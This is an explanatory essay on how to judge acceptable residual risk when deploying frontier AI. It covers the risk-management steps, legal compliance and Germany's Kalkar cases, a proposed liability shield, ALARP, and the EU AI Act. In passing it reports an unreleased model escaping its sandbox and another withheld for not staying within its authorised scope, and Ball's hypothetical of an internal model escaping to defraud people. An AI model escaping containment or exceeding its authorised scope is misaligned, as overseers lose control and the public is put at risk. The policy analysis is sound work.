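# Acceptable risk standards for deploying frontier AI systems

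## What acceptable risk means and who has to decide it

An acceptable-risk standard is a rule for judging whether the risk an activity still carries after precautions is small enough, or well enough justified, for the activity to go ahead. Regulators have long used such standards for nuclear plants, aircraft and ships. The same question now arises for frontier AI systems, which are general-purpose AI systems at or near the most capable level of their time. Such a system might help criminals attack a power grid or a terrorist obtain a biological weapon, and safeguards reduce that risk without eliminating it. Deployment means putting the system to use, inside the developer's own organisation (internal deployment) or for customers and the public (external deployment). Whoever deploys the system accepts some risk, largely on behalf of other people, and can do so without ever writing down how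 large it is. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a company whose release adds 0.01% to the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon.

### Risk, and what remains of it

The basic definitions come from general safety engineering. *Safety aspects* (2014), published by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC), defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The probability depends on how exposed people are to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm. A developer can work on any of these three factors. For an AI model that could assist a cyberattack, they would be the number of people with access who intend harm, the chance that one of them mounts an attack with the model's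 help, and defenders' ability to stop it in time.

Inherent risk is the level of risk before safeguards, and acceptance decisions concern residual risk, the level that remains after them. A test showing that a model can explain how to culture a pathogen is evidence about inherent risk. How much of that risk remains depends on how well refusals, monitoring and access controls withstand attempts to bypass them.

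Calling a model "safe" involves an unstated judgement of this kind. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and they advise against using the word "safe" as a label where it adds no information, because readers tend to take it to mean there is no risk. By this definition, testing alone cannot establish that a model is safe. Testing can help estimate the risk, but someone still has to decide whether that risk is tolerable.

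An acceptance criterion is a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues list several forms these rules take in other industries. A regulator may set a numerical limit, or require the operator to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, use the best available technology, or obtain the consent of the people exposed. They note that each form reflects an ethical view, which its users rarely make explicit. Fixing the rule in advance matters because a developer that has spent heavily on a finished model has a strong incentive to judge its risk acceptable.

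It also matters whose losses the criterion counts. Some established techniques measure how much risk an organisation can bear without endangering its own stability. This is useful for managing a company's finances, but it is a poor guide to how much danger the company may impose on other people. A release could pose a serious risk to the public but only a modest one to the company, particularly if the harm is hard to trace to the model that contributed to it.

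### Accepted in fact, or acceptable

People accept a risk when they go along with it, but the risk is acceptable only if it is right to run it or impose it. People may accept an unacceptable risk, as when residents live without complaint beside a leaking chemical works because nobody has told them about the leak. They may also reject an acceptable risk, such as that of a facility that would have made their community safer.

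Surveys and market behaviour can measure social acceptance, so PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, treats it as a mainly empirical concept and ethics as a normative one. *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability* argues that policymakers tend to look only at acceptance and so can miss morally important features of a technology, especially when its risks cross borders or fall on later generations. Frontier AI fits that description fairly well because a model released in one country is usually accessible in many others, and the people harmed by misuse need not be the developer's customers.

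Public attitudes are still some evidence of which risks are acceptable. According to the research reviewed in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (van de Poel, 2025), what people will tolerate depends on whether they chose the risk, who gets the benefits, how bad the worst outcome is, whether anyone could control or repair the damage, and how familiar the danger feels. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel thinks that familiarity arguably should not count, but that voluntariness and the distribution of risks and benefits are plainly legitimate ethical concerns. A public reaction can therefore reflect a real moral consideration or just a habit of perception, and we have to examine the reasons behind it to know which.

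ISO/IEC blur the distinction by defining tolerable risk as the level that is "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society" and treating "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms. This causes few problems for familiar products such as ladders and kettles, because buyers, courts and regulators have had generations to work out which risks they will accept. It is much less clear what society's current values imply about a model released last month. ISO/IEC do at least require a review of the tolerable level as knowledge and technology develop, which for frontier AI would mean reviewing it often.

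Even people who agree that the question is a moral one disagree about the answer. Van de Poel collects nine principles from the literature. One permits a risk if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms; another requires informed, voluntary consent; another asks whether the exposure belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that also works to the exposed person's advantage. A decision-maker unsure which principle is correct might try to average over them. The best-developed proposal of this kind, maximising expected choiceworthiness, gives each option *m* the score

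$$c_m = \sum_i p_i \, c_{m,i}$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the decision-maker's confidence in moral theory *i* and *c<sub>m,i</sub>* is how strongly that theory favours the option. Van de Poel works through a hypothetical pandemic decision with confidence of 0.3 in utilitarianism, 0.5 in a theory of social justice and 0.2 in libertarianism. A full lockdown scores 20, 50 and 0 on the three theories, hence 31 overall, against 26 for a partial lockdown and 26 for none.

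But he rejects the method because it assumes that 50 points of social justice and 50 points of utility measure the same thing, and because the resulting total gives the public no reason they could examine or dispute. He prefers deliberation that tries to bring principles and judgements about cases into a coherent whole. Deliberation is harder to audit than a formula, but his objection about public reasons seems right for frontier AI, where the people who bear the risk are mostly not the people who calculate the total.

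### Where the decision falls

Risk management is the routine by which organisations get from a hazard to a decision. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, adapt the standard sequence to frontier AI. Before it begins, the organisation defines the system's intended use and sets its acceptance criteria. The work then runs as follows:

1. Identify what could go wrong, including misuse that the developer does not intend but can foresee.
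2. Analyse each risk, using tests, expert judgement and incident reports to estimate likelihood and severity.
3. Evaluate the estimate by comparing it with the acceptance criteria.
4. Reduce the risk if it fails the comparison, then analyse and evaluate it again.
5. Decide whether and how to deploy, once the residual risk passes.

The organisation decides whether to accept the risk at the third step, and it may repeat the cycle several times before it does. Deployment is a further choice, since a developer whose model has passed can still release it gradually, limit it to vetted users or hold it back for other reasons. Google DeepMind, the AI developer owned by Google's parent company, separates the stages in its safety framework, its published policy on severe risks. According to *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, the framework moves from inherent-risk assessment through mitigation to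 residual-risk assessment, and only then to risk acceptance.

The third step is harder for AI than the diagram suggests, for two reasons. First, the risk estimate is uncertain, so a criterion needs some margin for error. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave this margin out, although the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for it. Second, a model carries many risks at once, and developers mostly judge them one by one. It is not settled how to add a risk of cyberattack to a risk of mass manipulation, or whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

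Internal deployment lacks the visible moment of release by which a decision about external deployment must be made. Developers often use their most capable systems in-house first, for work such as coding or research, and Ziosi and colleagues report that outsiders know far less about how companies make these decisions. Some researchers suspect that companies largely lack internal procedures for them. Yet a model used only in-house can still do damage through the systems it can reach. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has said that keeping a system in-house does not remove the risk. A decision on whether the risk is acceptable therefore has to come before the first internal use, and another before release, because the people exposed and the safeguards in place are different.

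In American civil aviation, a government agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures, and manufacturers design to that figure. In frontier AI, the developer typically writes the criterion, estimates the risk, compares the two and decides whether to deploy, even though it stands to profit from deployment. The developer may also not explain the basis for its criterion. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found a boundary of acceptable risk in Anthropic's safety framework at the time, but no explanation of how the company had chosen it. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate actors to set limits on risk, but urge companies to start experimenting in the meantime.

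By late 2026 developers were deciding for themselves what risk was acceptable, and were delaying or withholding models as a result. OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). In September it withheld a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that did not stay within its authorised scope as well as the company wanted, and it released a successor in November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Anthropic delayed the training of new models by six weeks. OpenAI says that it makes such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg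 Brockman, now argue that society should decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence, but they leave open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

### Five standards

Five positions compete to supply the missing criterion.

- On the legal-compliance standard, residual risk is acceptable once the operator has met all its legal obligations.
- Those who weigh risk against cost and benefit accept a risk when the benefits justify it, or when reducing it further would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth (the rule known as ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable").
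- Advocates of fixed limits would forbid deployment above a stated level of risk, or above a level of model ability that stands in for one, unless further safeguards bring the risk down.
- A comparative standard looks only at marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline such as the models already available.
- The most demanding position asks the developer to prove, in a structured argument called a safety case, that the system is safe enough for its stated use, and asks the public to consent to what remains.

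These can agree about an easy case and part company over a hard one, which is easier to see with numbers.

### An invented deployment

This example and its figures are invented. A developer is about to release a frontier AI system to customers and the public, with its planned safeguards in place. Compared with a world that has no such models, the system adds an estimated 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an event that kills 10,000 people, or one expected death a year. The probability could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, which gives a range of 0.1 to 10 expected deaths a year.

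Rival developers already sell similar models, and someone who wanted to cause the event could use one of those instead. Compared with the world as it is, the new system therefore adds only 1 in 50,000 to the annual probability of the event, or 0.2 expected deaths a year.

The developer could also add one more safeguard. It would cost $40 million a year and would halve the risk of 1 in 10,000.

| Feature of the invented deployment | Figure |
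|---|---|
| Deaths if the event happens | 10,000 |
| Yearly probability added, compared with a world without such models | 1 in 10,000 |
| Plausible range of that probability | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Yearly probability added, given rivals' models | 1 in 50,000 |
| Benefit of the model | $2 billion a year |
| Cost of the further safeguard | $40 million a year |
| Yearly probability with that safeguard, compared with a world without such models | 1 in 20,000 |
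| Value of preventing one death | $13 million |
| Legal obligations | All met |

The $13 million figure is for comparing safety measures that each slightly lower the risk to a great many people. It does not put a price on any particular person's life. "One expected death a year" here describes an event that would kill 10,000 people together but almost certainly will not happen in any given year. If the risk stays the same for ten years, the chance that the event happens at least once is about 1 in 1,000. An activity that reliably killed one person every year would have the same expected toll.

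## The case for legal compliance as the standard

Under the legal-compliance standard, the remaining risk from the invented deployment is acceptable, whatever its size, if the developer has met all its legal obligations. No other fact about the deployment is relevant. Compliance is therefore sufficient, but the standard leaves open whether it is also necessary. It would be odd if every breach made a risk unacceptable, since a developer that files a report two days late has broken the law without making anyone less safe.

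Legal obligations include more than statutes, because courts in many countries also enforce a general duty to take reasonable precautions. A developer that followed every statute but was careless may therefore not have complied.

### Three claims about compliance

Someone who defends compliance may be making any of three claims. The most practical is that compliance should shield a developer from liability, so that people harmed through its model cannot sue it for compensation. A legislature can have reasons for granting a shield that have little to do with whether the risk was acceptable. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives the example of vaccines, which lawsuits had made so hard to manufacture and sell that the US federal government created a separate compensation scheme to keep them viable. The law can also permit an activity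 and still make the operator pay for the harm. From the mid-twentieth century, American courts increasingly held manufacturers strictly liable for their products, however much care they had taken, but selling those products remained lawful.

A second claim is that compliance is evidence of adequate care. This evidence is stronger when the rules are sound and fit the system well, but other evidence can outweigh it.

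The third claim is the legal-compliance standard itself, which holds that compliance makes the remaining risk morally acceptable. This claim is much stronger, because it implies that no fact about a particular model could make the risk unacceptable as long as the law stays the same and the developer obeys it.

Suppose a developer has done everything the law requires, then finds in its own testing a simple trick that gets its model to answer questions about dangerous pathogens. Suppose also that no rule or general duty of care obliges it to fix the flaw or tell anyone. Its compliance record is now very weak evidence of adequate care. Compliance may still protect it from liability, depending on how the legislature worded the statute. The moral claim, that legal compliance makes a risk acceptable, implies that the risk is just as acceptable as it was before the discovery. Most people would find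 that hard to believe, so the moral claim needs a strong argument.

### Why lawmakers might have the last word

The best argument for legal compliance is that a society has to decide which risks to accept before its members agree on the answer. Van de Poel's nine principles lead to conflicting conclusions about which risks it is right to impose, and careful people still disagree about them. Society therefore needs a procedure whose results people can accept even when they think a particular result is wrong. An elected legislature provides one, because people exposed to the risk have a vote, opponents can argue in public, and a later majority can reverse the decision. A company's board offers the public none of this, and the company has a financial stake in the answer. If a legislature has decided how much danger to accept from frontier AI in return for its benefits, a developer that complies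 is carrying out a public decision.

Ball similarly argues that legislatures, not a technical agency, should settle the economic conflicts that AI will cause. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies may all press for rules that slow the technology down, and he thinks weighing their interests against everyone else's is political work. He is not discussing catastrophic risk, but the reasoning seems to carry over, since weighing some people's safety against other people's benefit is at least as political as weighing lawyers' incomes against cheap legal advice.

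However, a legislature can accept a risk only on behalf of the people it represents, and a frontier model sold worldwide also endangers people in other countries, who had no vote in the matter.

Defenders of compliance can also argue that it is predictable, since a developer that knows the required tests and safeguards in advance can plan for them. The main alternative in the United States is tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation and a court decides afterwards whether the defendant was careful enough. Ball argues that this gives companies poor guidance, because most cases are dismissed or settled and so set no precedent, and juries have awarded very different sums for similar harms. By the 1980s the uncertainty was so great that makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment, as well as day-care providers and municipalities, struggled to buy insurance. Later reforms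 made the system more predictable, as he acknowledges, but the first real standards for frontier AI could still come from a judge and jury with no expertise in it.

A developer that pays for an expensive safeguard on its own may lose customers to competitors that do not. A statute removes that risk among the competitors it covers by holding them all to the same rule.

Finally, no set of precautions reduces risk to zero, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. But this doesn't settle whether existing law sets a sensible limit, or any limit at all.

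### The Kalkar reactor

The closest legal precedent concerns the SNR-300 nuclear power station at Kalkar, Germany, a fast breeder reactor designed to produce plutonium for further fuel. German authorities granted a first partial construction permit in December 1972, and the owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to have it revoked. A local court rejected the claim, but the higher administrative court in Münster took the dangers of plutonium more seriously. According to OVG Muenster's *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act* (1977), the Act was unconstitutional insofar as it allowed fast breeders to be licensed, because it conflicted with the separation of powers, parliamentary democracy and the rule of law. The court wanted parliament to set more concrete criteria, and it referred the question to a higher court.

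In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the German Constitutional Court upheld the Atomic Energy Act. The judges agreed that only the legislature could decide whether to permit nuclear power, because the decision so deeply affects citizens' freedom and living conditions. But they held that parliament had already made that decision by passing the Act, which also covered fast breeder reactors, and did not have to declare separately that it accepted their risks. Parliament bore the political responsibility for the consequences, and the judges said they had no legal criteria for replacing its assessment with their own.

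The court seems to endorse the argument from democratic authority, but the Act's requirements make the case less convenient for AI developers. An operator could get a licence only if it took "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology" to prevent damage.

The Constitutional Court compared the Atomic Energy Act's wording with two weaker formulas that legislatures use. If a law refers to "generally recognized technical rules", an agency need only find out what most practising technicians think. That is easy to apply, but it lags behind new technology. If a law refers to the "state of the art", general recognition is not required, but agencies and courts have more difficulty establishing the facts. The Atomic Energy Act went further and tied the duty to scientific knowledge. For frontier AI, the weakest formula would require a developer to do roughly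 what most other developers already do. The strongest would require it to take the precautions that current research shows to be necessary, even if no competitor had taken them.

The Act set no numerical limit on risk. The judges accepted this because the executive could adjust safety requirements as knowledge grew, whereas rigid rules would come "at the expense of safety". But they required the probability of an accident to be as low as possible, and lower the more serious the type and consequences of the harm.

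No precaution can remove all danger. The Act did not tolerate residual damage, but it allowed a licence even when nobody could rule out future damage with absolute certainty. German lawyers call this limit the "threshold of practical reason", a phrase from the judgment. The uncertainties beyond it come from the limits of human knowledge, and all citizens have to bear them as a burden of living in a technological society.

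The same court addressed the point again in a case about particle physics, BVerfG (2010). A German citizen wanted her government to make CERN, the European physics laboratory, limit the energy of its new collider. She feared that it would create miniature black holes that might destroy the Earth. The court ruled against her. Most of the scientists who had examined the scenario ruled it out, and the minority claimed only that nobody had refuted it.

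But the BVerfG limited what counts as residual risk. The greater the potential harm to life or health, the lower the probability at which the state has to act, and an outcome of "apocalyptic" proportions must be practically excluded by the standards of current science and technology. If scientists discuss an intelligible route to catastrophe, or experts cannot entirely exclude one, public authorities must take suitable precautions, or hold back if they are themselves helping to create the risk. The court requires citizens to tolerate only purely hypothetical chains of events that lie beyond any such reasonable doubt.

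One reason people must accept residual risk is that nobody can remove it. Another is that a right to be free of it would stop activities that the constitution also protects. Kersten (2012), in *A Farewell to Residual Risk*, points out that the freedoms of research, profession and property cover many risky activities, and large experiments would hardly be possible if researchers had to rule out every surprise beforehand. These are good reasons to accept risks that nobody knows how to remove, but they don't apply to risks that a company could remove by spending more money.

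The German judges use "residual risk" to mean the risk that remains after every precaution that current science calls for. This is narrower than the term's meaning in safety engineering, which covers the risk that remains after any safeguards, good or poor. The conclusion that citizens must bear residual risk applies only to the narrower sense.

The case for compliance depends heavily on what the law requires. If a law requires every precaution that current knowledge supports, a compliant developer leaves only dangers that nobody knows how to prevent. If it only requires the developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, a compliant developer may also leave any danger the framework omits, including some it knows about and could afford to fix. The reasoning in *Kalkar* supports accepting only the risks left under the first kind of law. The operator at Kalkar also did not certify its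 own compliance, because a public authority had to be satisfied with the precautions before it could issue a licence.

Even under a strict law, deciding what counts as residual risk takes judgement. In its *Judgment of 21 January 2021* (2021), Germany's Federal Administrative Court (BVerwG) accepted that a deliberate air crash may count as residual risk for certain storage areas at a decommissioned nuclear plant. Residual risk can evidently include dangers that are easy to imagine and well understood, provided the authorities have assessed them for the site.

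A legislature can also change its mind, and the Constitutional Court said that new developments might oblige it to reconsider. Kersten recounts that after the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, the German parliament voted 513 to 79 to speed up the end of nuclear power. Eight plants had to stop production when the amendment took effect on 6 August, and the others had closing dates up to the end of 2022. Parliament relied on an ethics commission, which observed that Fukushima had not changed the risks of nuclear energy but had made more people aware that large accidents could really happen.

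The moral claim awkwardly implies that a compliant operator of one of the eight plants was running an acceptable risk on 5 August and an unacceptable one a day later, although the reactor's chance of an accident had not changed. A defender can reply that the public's decision determines whether a risk is acceptable, and that the decision had changed. This reply is consistent, but on this view parliament could not have been wrong in July, even though its own reason for acting was that it had come to see the danger more clearly. The law also treated the remaining plants as too risky to keep yet acceptable for up to ten more years, which Kersten calls paradoxical.

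### A shield for certified developers

Ball's proposal, like the Kalkar arrangement, sets a demanding standard for developers under public authority, but the reward for meeting it is protection from lawsuits. A legislature would set up a commission to license private bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry. Each body would publish safety and security standards, and developers could choose to be certified by one of these bodies and audited every year. A certified developer would be immune from all tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.

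A developer loses the shield if it behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, and the private body can withdraw it for non-compliance. The shield does not cover duties under statutes such as civil-rights or consumer law, or harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as when an internally deployed model escapes its secure environment and defrauds people. Ball also suggests weaker versions. The full shield might apply only below a certain number of deaths or amount of property damage, such as $500 million. Above that threshold, or even for every claim, the developer might get only a rebuttable presumption, meaning the court assumes it took reasonable care unless the victim shows otherwise.

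That weaker version turns the evidence claim into a legal rule. The full shield goes further, since it would protect a certified developer from liability for any carelessness short of gross negligence. Victims would then have no claim against the developer, even if more care would have prevented the harm.

Ball defends the shield mainly by comparing AI with other technologies that almost everything else depends on. Fraud victims cannot sue the telephone company whose lines the fraudster used, and nobody expects an electricity company to pay for crimes committed with a computer. Liability for negligence depends partly on whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable. Ball argues that this test does not work for AI, because intelligence plays a part in everything people do and so almost any misuse is foreseeable. The comparison is persuasive for everyday fraud but less so for biological weapons,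 where a developer can test for the specific danger and block it in ways that a telephone company cannot.

Another problem for Ball's proposal is that developers may flock to the most lenient certifier. His answer is that the commission could revoke that certifier's licence, which would immediately end protection for every developer it had certified. Ball himself calls this a blunt instrument. It gives developers a reason to avoid a lax certifier only if they believe the commission would really strip several large companies of protection because of one company's failure.

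Ball does not make the moral claim that complying with existing law makes the remaining risk acceptable. He wants certified developers to meet a higher standard of care than the law now requires, and he calls it unjust to leave the whole burden of large-scale misuse to the police and the taxpayer. He returned to the subject after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that the company considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he rejects both a hands-off policy and a licensing agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration. He asks for transparency rules and for private organisations that check developers' claims about their safeguards. These organisations would have little to do if legal compliance already made the remaining risk acceptable.

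Doubts about AI catastrophe do not lead to the moral claim either. An essay in the Breakthrough Journal is sceptical of most talk of human extinction, but still holds that AI brings real risks that both its creators and governments need to account for.

### Late law, captured law and minimum law

A common objection is that law lags behind technology. Ball gives the example of lawmakers' attempts to define frontier models by measurable characteristics. Many of their thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which were plainly at the frontier but owe much of their ability to a later stage of training. Developers also update their models almost weekly, so the model that a rule covers may soon change.

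The best reply, found in *Kalkar*, is to write the law so that its demands grow with knowledge. A duty to take the precautions that science calls for does not need an amendment each time researchers discover a new attack. But such a duty is less predictable. The Constitutional Court acknowledged that vague terms leave the difficult decisions to agencies and courts, and that citizens have to tolerate some legal uncertainty as a result. Defenders of compliance therefore cannot fully claim both that the law tells developers what to do and that it keeps up with science. A precise list of duties goes out of date, and under an open-ended duty a developer may not know whether it has complied until an agency or a court decides. The difficulty is greater for AI than for reactors because researchers still do not fully understand how the models work, so there is less settled knowledge for an open-ended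 duty to refer to.

Lag also weakens the argument from authority. If a legislature has passed no law about a danger, it may have considered the danger and accepted it, or it may never have thought about it. In a free society a company may generally do what no law forbids, but the lack of a law does not show that anyone weighed the risk on the public's behalf, as the German parliament had at least done for nuclear power in general.

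Another objection is that the regulated companies help write the rules. Ball draws on public choice economics, which studies the incentives of officials, lobbyists and politicians. An industry can capture its regulator without corruption, because in a complex technical field the companies know far more than the officials, who find it hard not to defer to them. He adds that many powerful professions stand to lose from AI and may push in the opposite direction, so the law could be too strict as easily as too lax.

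Defenders of legal compliance can fairly reply that the usual alternative, in which developers write their own acceptance criteria, is worse because it gives the regulated party complete control of the rule. This is a good reason to prefer even an imperfect law to self-regulation. It is a weaker reason to let that law settle which risks are acceptable, because the moral case for deferring to the law depends on the law reflecting the public's judgement, and the more industry has shaped the law, the less it does. Compliance can still be evidence of care when industry has partly captured the law, since a court or an auditor can give it less weight.

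The most basic objection is that the law sets a minimum. Plenty of legal conduct is wrong, and people do not normally think that obeying the law settles what they owe to others. One reply is that safety law differs from the law on, say, lying to friends, which the state deliberately leaves mostly to conscience. A statute like the Atomic Energy Act is meant to settle the whole question, and because it already requires the best possible protection, there is little more to demand. This is right, but it depends on the statute being that strict.

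The other reply is that a developer which goes beyond the law substitutes its own judgement for the legislature's. That objection would be serious if the developer wanted to impose more risk than the law allows, but it is much weaker when the developer wants to impose less. The law permits the developer to release the model but does not require it to, and a company that adds a safeguard or delays a release does not override anyone's rights. It may deprive the public of some benefit, but companies often decline to sell useful products.

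Developers also know things about their models that lawmakers do not. A legislature can accept a risk on the public's behalf only if it has some idea of that risk, so it cannot have accepted the risk from a flaw that the developer found and did not disclose. The moral claim is most plausible where lawmakers have dealt with the kind of danger in question, the law requires the precautions that current knowledge supports, and the developer has told the authorities what it knows. Under those conditions, compliance does much to make the remaining risk acceptable, but mainly because the law is strict and the developer has been candid.

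### The verdict on the invented deployment

Under the legal-compliance standard, the developer in the invented example may deploy its system now without the further safeguard, because it has met all its legal obligations and the law does not require the safeguard. The developer may still spend the $40 million a year out of generosity or prudence.

The verdict is the same at both ends of the plausible range of risk, although the expected toll is a hundred times higher at one end than at the other. It also doesn't change because rivals sell similar models or because the safeguard would halve the risk.

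The same system would be treated differently under a statute worded like the Atomic Energy Act. The developer has identified the danger in the example and estimated its probability, so it would be hard to describe the danger as a hypothetical possibility beyond reasonable doubt. The developer also knows of a measure that would halve that probability. An authority bound to keep the probability as low as possible would very likely require the measure before release, and might refuse permission even then.

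## Standards that weigh risk against cost and benefit

Standards that weigh risk against cost and benefit compare what a precaution achieves with what it costs. A law that instead demanded every available precaution would make the hypothetical developer buy its further safeguard whether it cost $40 million a year or $4 billion. That seems excessive, since money spent on a tiny reduction in one danger could often save more lives elsewhere. Plain cost-benefit analysis gives a dollar of cost the same weight as a dollar's worth of safety. ALARP, which requires an operator to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", is designed to give safety more weight than cost.

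### The mine roof

ALARP goes back to an English case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal had to decide whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" was narrower than "physically possible". The owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it, and could omit the precaution only by showing that the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight the cost should have.

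Under the judgment, therefore, the owner must take a precaution even if it costs somewhat more than it is worth, unless the owner can prove that the cost is excessive. This burden of proof would matter a good deal for frontier AI, because the developer holds most of the evidence about its own model.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, bases its guidance for inspectors on this case. According to HSE, a company's ability to afford a precaution is irrelevant, so a struggling start-up would need the same safeguards as a large company. A practice may also be inadequate even if the whole industry follows it. If several options pass the test, the company must choose the one that leaves the least risk, even when a slightly riskier one is much cheaper.

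### Three regions of risk

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) gives the fullest statement of the approach, starting from three simpler criteria that regulators use. An equity-based criterion gives everyone a right to a certain level of protection, usually by setting a maximum risk. A utility-based criterion compares the benefits of a precaution with its cost. A technology-based criterion requires state-of-the-art controls whatever the circumstances.

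HSE finds fault with each of these three approaches when a regulator applies it everywhere. Fixed rights to protection tend to make regulators plan for unrealistic worst cases. Comparing costs with benefits sets no upper limit on risk, although society regards some dangers as unacceptable whatever the benefits. A rule requiring the best technology would oblige furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as a medicines factory.

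HSE's framework combines the three criteria by dividing risks into regions, an idea it had published in 1992 for nuclear power stations:

- In the unacceptable region, the operator must reduce the risk or give up the activity, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it.
- In the tolerable region, people put up with the risk to secure the benefits, provided that the operator has assessed it properly, keeps it as low as reasonably practicable and reviews it periodically.
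- In the broadly acceptable region, the risk is comparable to those that people treat as trivial in daily life. HSE does not usually ask for more, but the operator must still take any precaution that is reasonably practicable.

As a guide, HSE sets the lower boundary at a 1 in 1 million chance of death per year for any individual. The upper boundary is 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for people outside the workplace who are put at risk for the benefit of society as a whole. HSE sets a separate limit for accidents that could kill many people at once. It notes that the individual limits rarely constrain industries, since most keep risks far below them, so decisions usually concern risks in the middle region.

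Frontier AI would fit awkwardly into this scheme. Suppose the invented deployment exposes 100 million people. With one expected death a year, each person's yearly risk is 1 in 100 million, a hundredth of the lower boundary. A system that might kill 10,000 people in a day would then be broadly acceptable if judged by individual risk alone. HSE avoids this conclusion by also counting "societal concerns", which include aversion to large accidents. It thinks society minds one accident that kills ten people more than ten accidents that kill one each.

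HSE is reviewing its guidelines for inspectors, but said in June 2025 that it did not intend to change the framework's principles.

### Applying a disproportion factor

An analyst needs to put a price on a precaution's effect on safety to compare it with the precaution's cost. In 2001 the UK's Health and Safety Executive valued preventing a fatality at about £1 million. This means an average person would pay about £10 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, so 100,000 such people would together pay about £1 million to prevent one expected death.

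A disproportion factor (DF) then states how far cost may exceed benefit before the disproportion becomes gross. The operator may leave out a precaution only if

$$\frac{\text{cost of the precaution}}{\text{value of the harm it prevents}} > \text{DF}$$

With a factor of 1, this is ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The courts have never set a higher number, and HSE has no formula for calculating one. Its nuclear specialists start from figures that HSE gave the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public.

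HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through the case of a chemical plant that has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion. The explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340, 40 of them permanently. Over the plant's 25-year life, the deaths that the company could expect to prevent by eliminating the risk are worth

$$20 \times £1{,}336{,}800 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} \times 25 = £6{,}684$$

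and the injuries bring the total to about £9,300. HSE considers a factor above 10 unlikely here, so the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000. That is a strikingly small sum for preventing a disaster, but the disaster has only a 1 in 4,000 chance of happening during the plant's life.

HSE does not judge precautions by cost-benefit analysis alone. Such an analysis cannot justify an intolerable risk or excuse a company from established good practice, and a company that uses one to reject a precaution usually has to test how the result changes with its assumptions. If an input could be wrong by a factor of three, a cost above the limit but less than three times it is not compelling evidence against the precaution. For everyday hazards, inspectors mostly compare a company's conduct with good practice and need no explicit calculation. Frontier AI has much less settled practice,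 so a regulator applying ALARP would have to rely more on calculations with very uncertain inputs.

### "As far as possible" in the EU AI Act

The European Commission used stricter wording when it proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. Draft Article 9 required providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development, and it mentioned no cost limit. The remaining risk had to be "judged acceptable". These requirements are separate from the duties that the final Act places on general-purpose models.

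*Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) traces the wording "as far as possible" to the EU's rules on medical devices. Those rules define it as reducing risk without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, but the draft AI Act left out that qualification. The Commission had read the wording strictly in 2010, when it objected to a medical-device standard that treated the phrase as similar to ALARP. The standard's publisher later confirmed that European manufacturers could not take economic considerations into account. An association of the bodies that certify devices reported uncertainty about where manufacturers should stop reducing risk. Some consultants told their clients to put the economic analysis in a separate document.

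Fraser and Bello y Villarino conclude that forbidding companies to consider cost mostly leads them to hide the calculation. There is always one more measure to try, so every provider has to stop somewhere. Under the draft, it would probably stop at the "state of the art", which in practice may mean whatever the large technology companies do. They point out that Google had recently announced it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted to keep up with OpenAI. Commercial pressure could therefore have loosened a legal standard that looked strict as written.

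They prefer a test of reasonableness, which openly considers how likely and how severe the harm is, what a precaution costs and how much it reduces the system's usefulness. A speed limit of five kilometres an hour would save lives but destroy most of the value of driving. The test can also count against deployment if a system remains too dangerous for the good it does, even after the provider has done everything possible to make it safe. They suggest ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") as a compromise. Under ALARP, the greater the danger, the further the cost of a required precaution can exceed its benefit, which suits a technology with a small chance of very grave harm.

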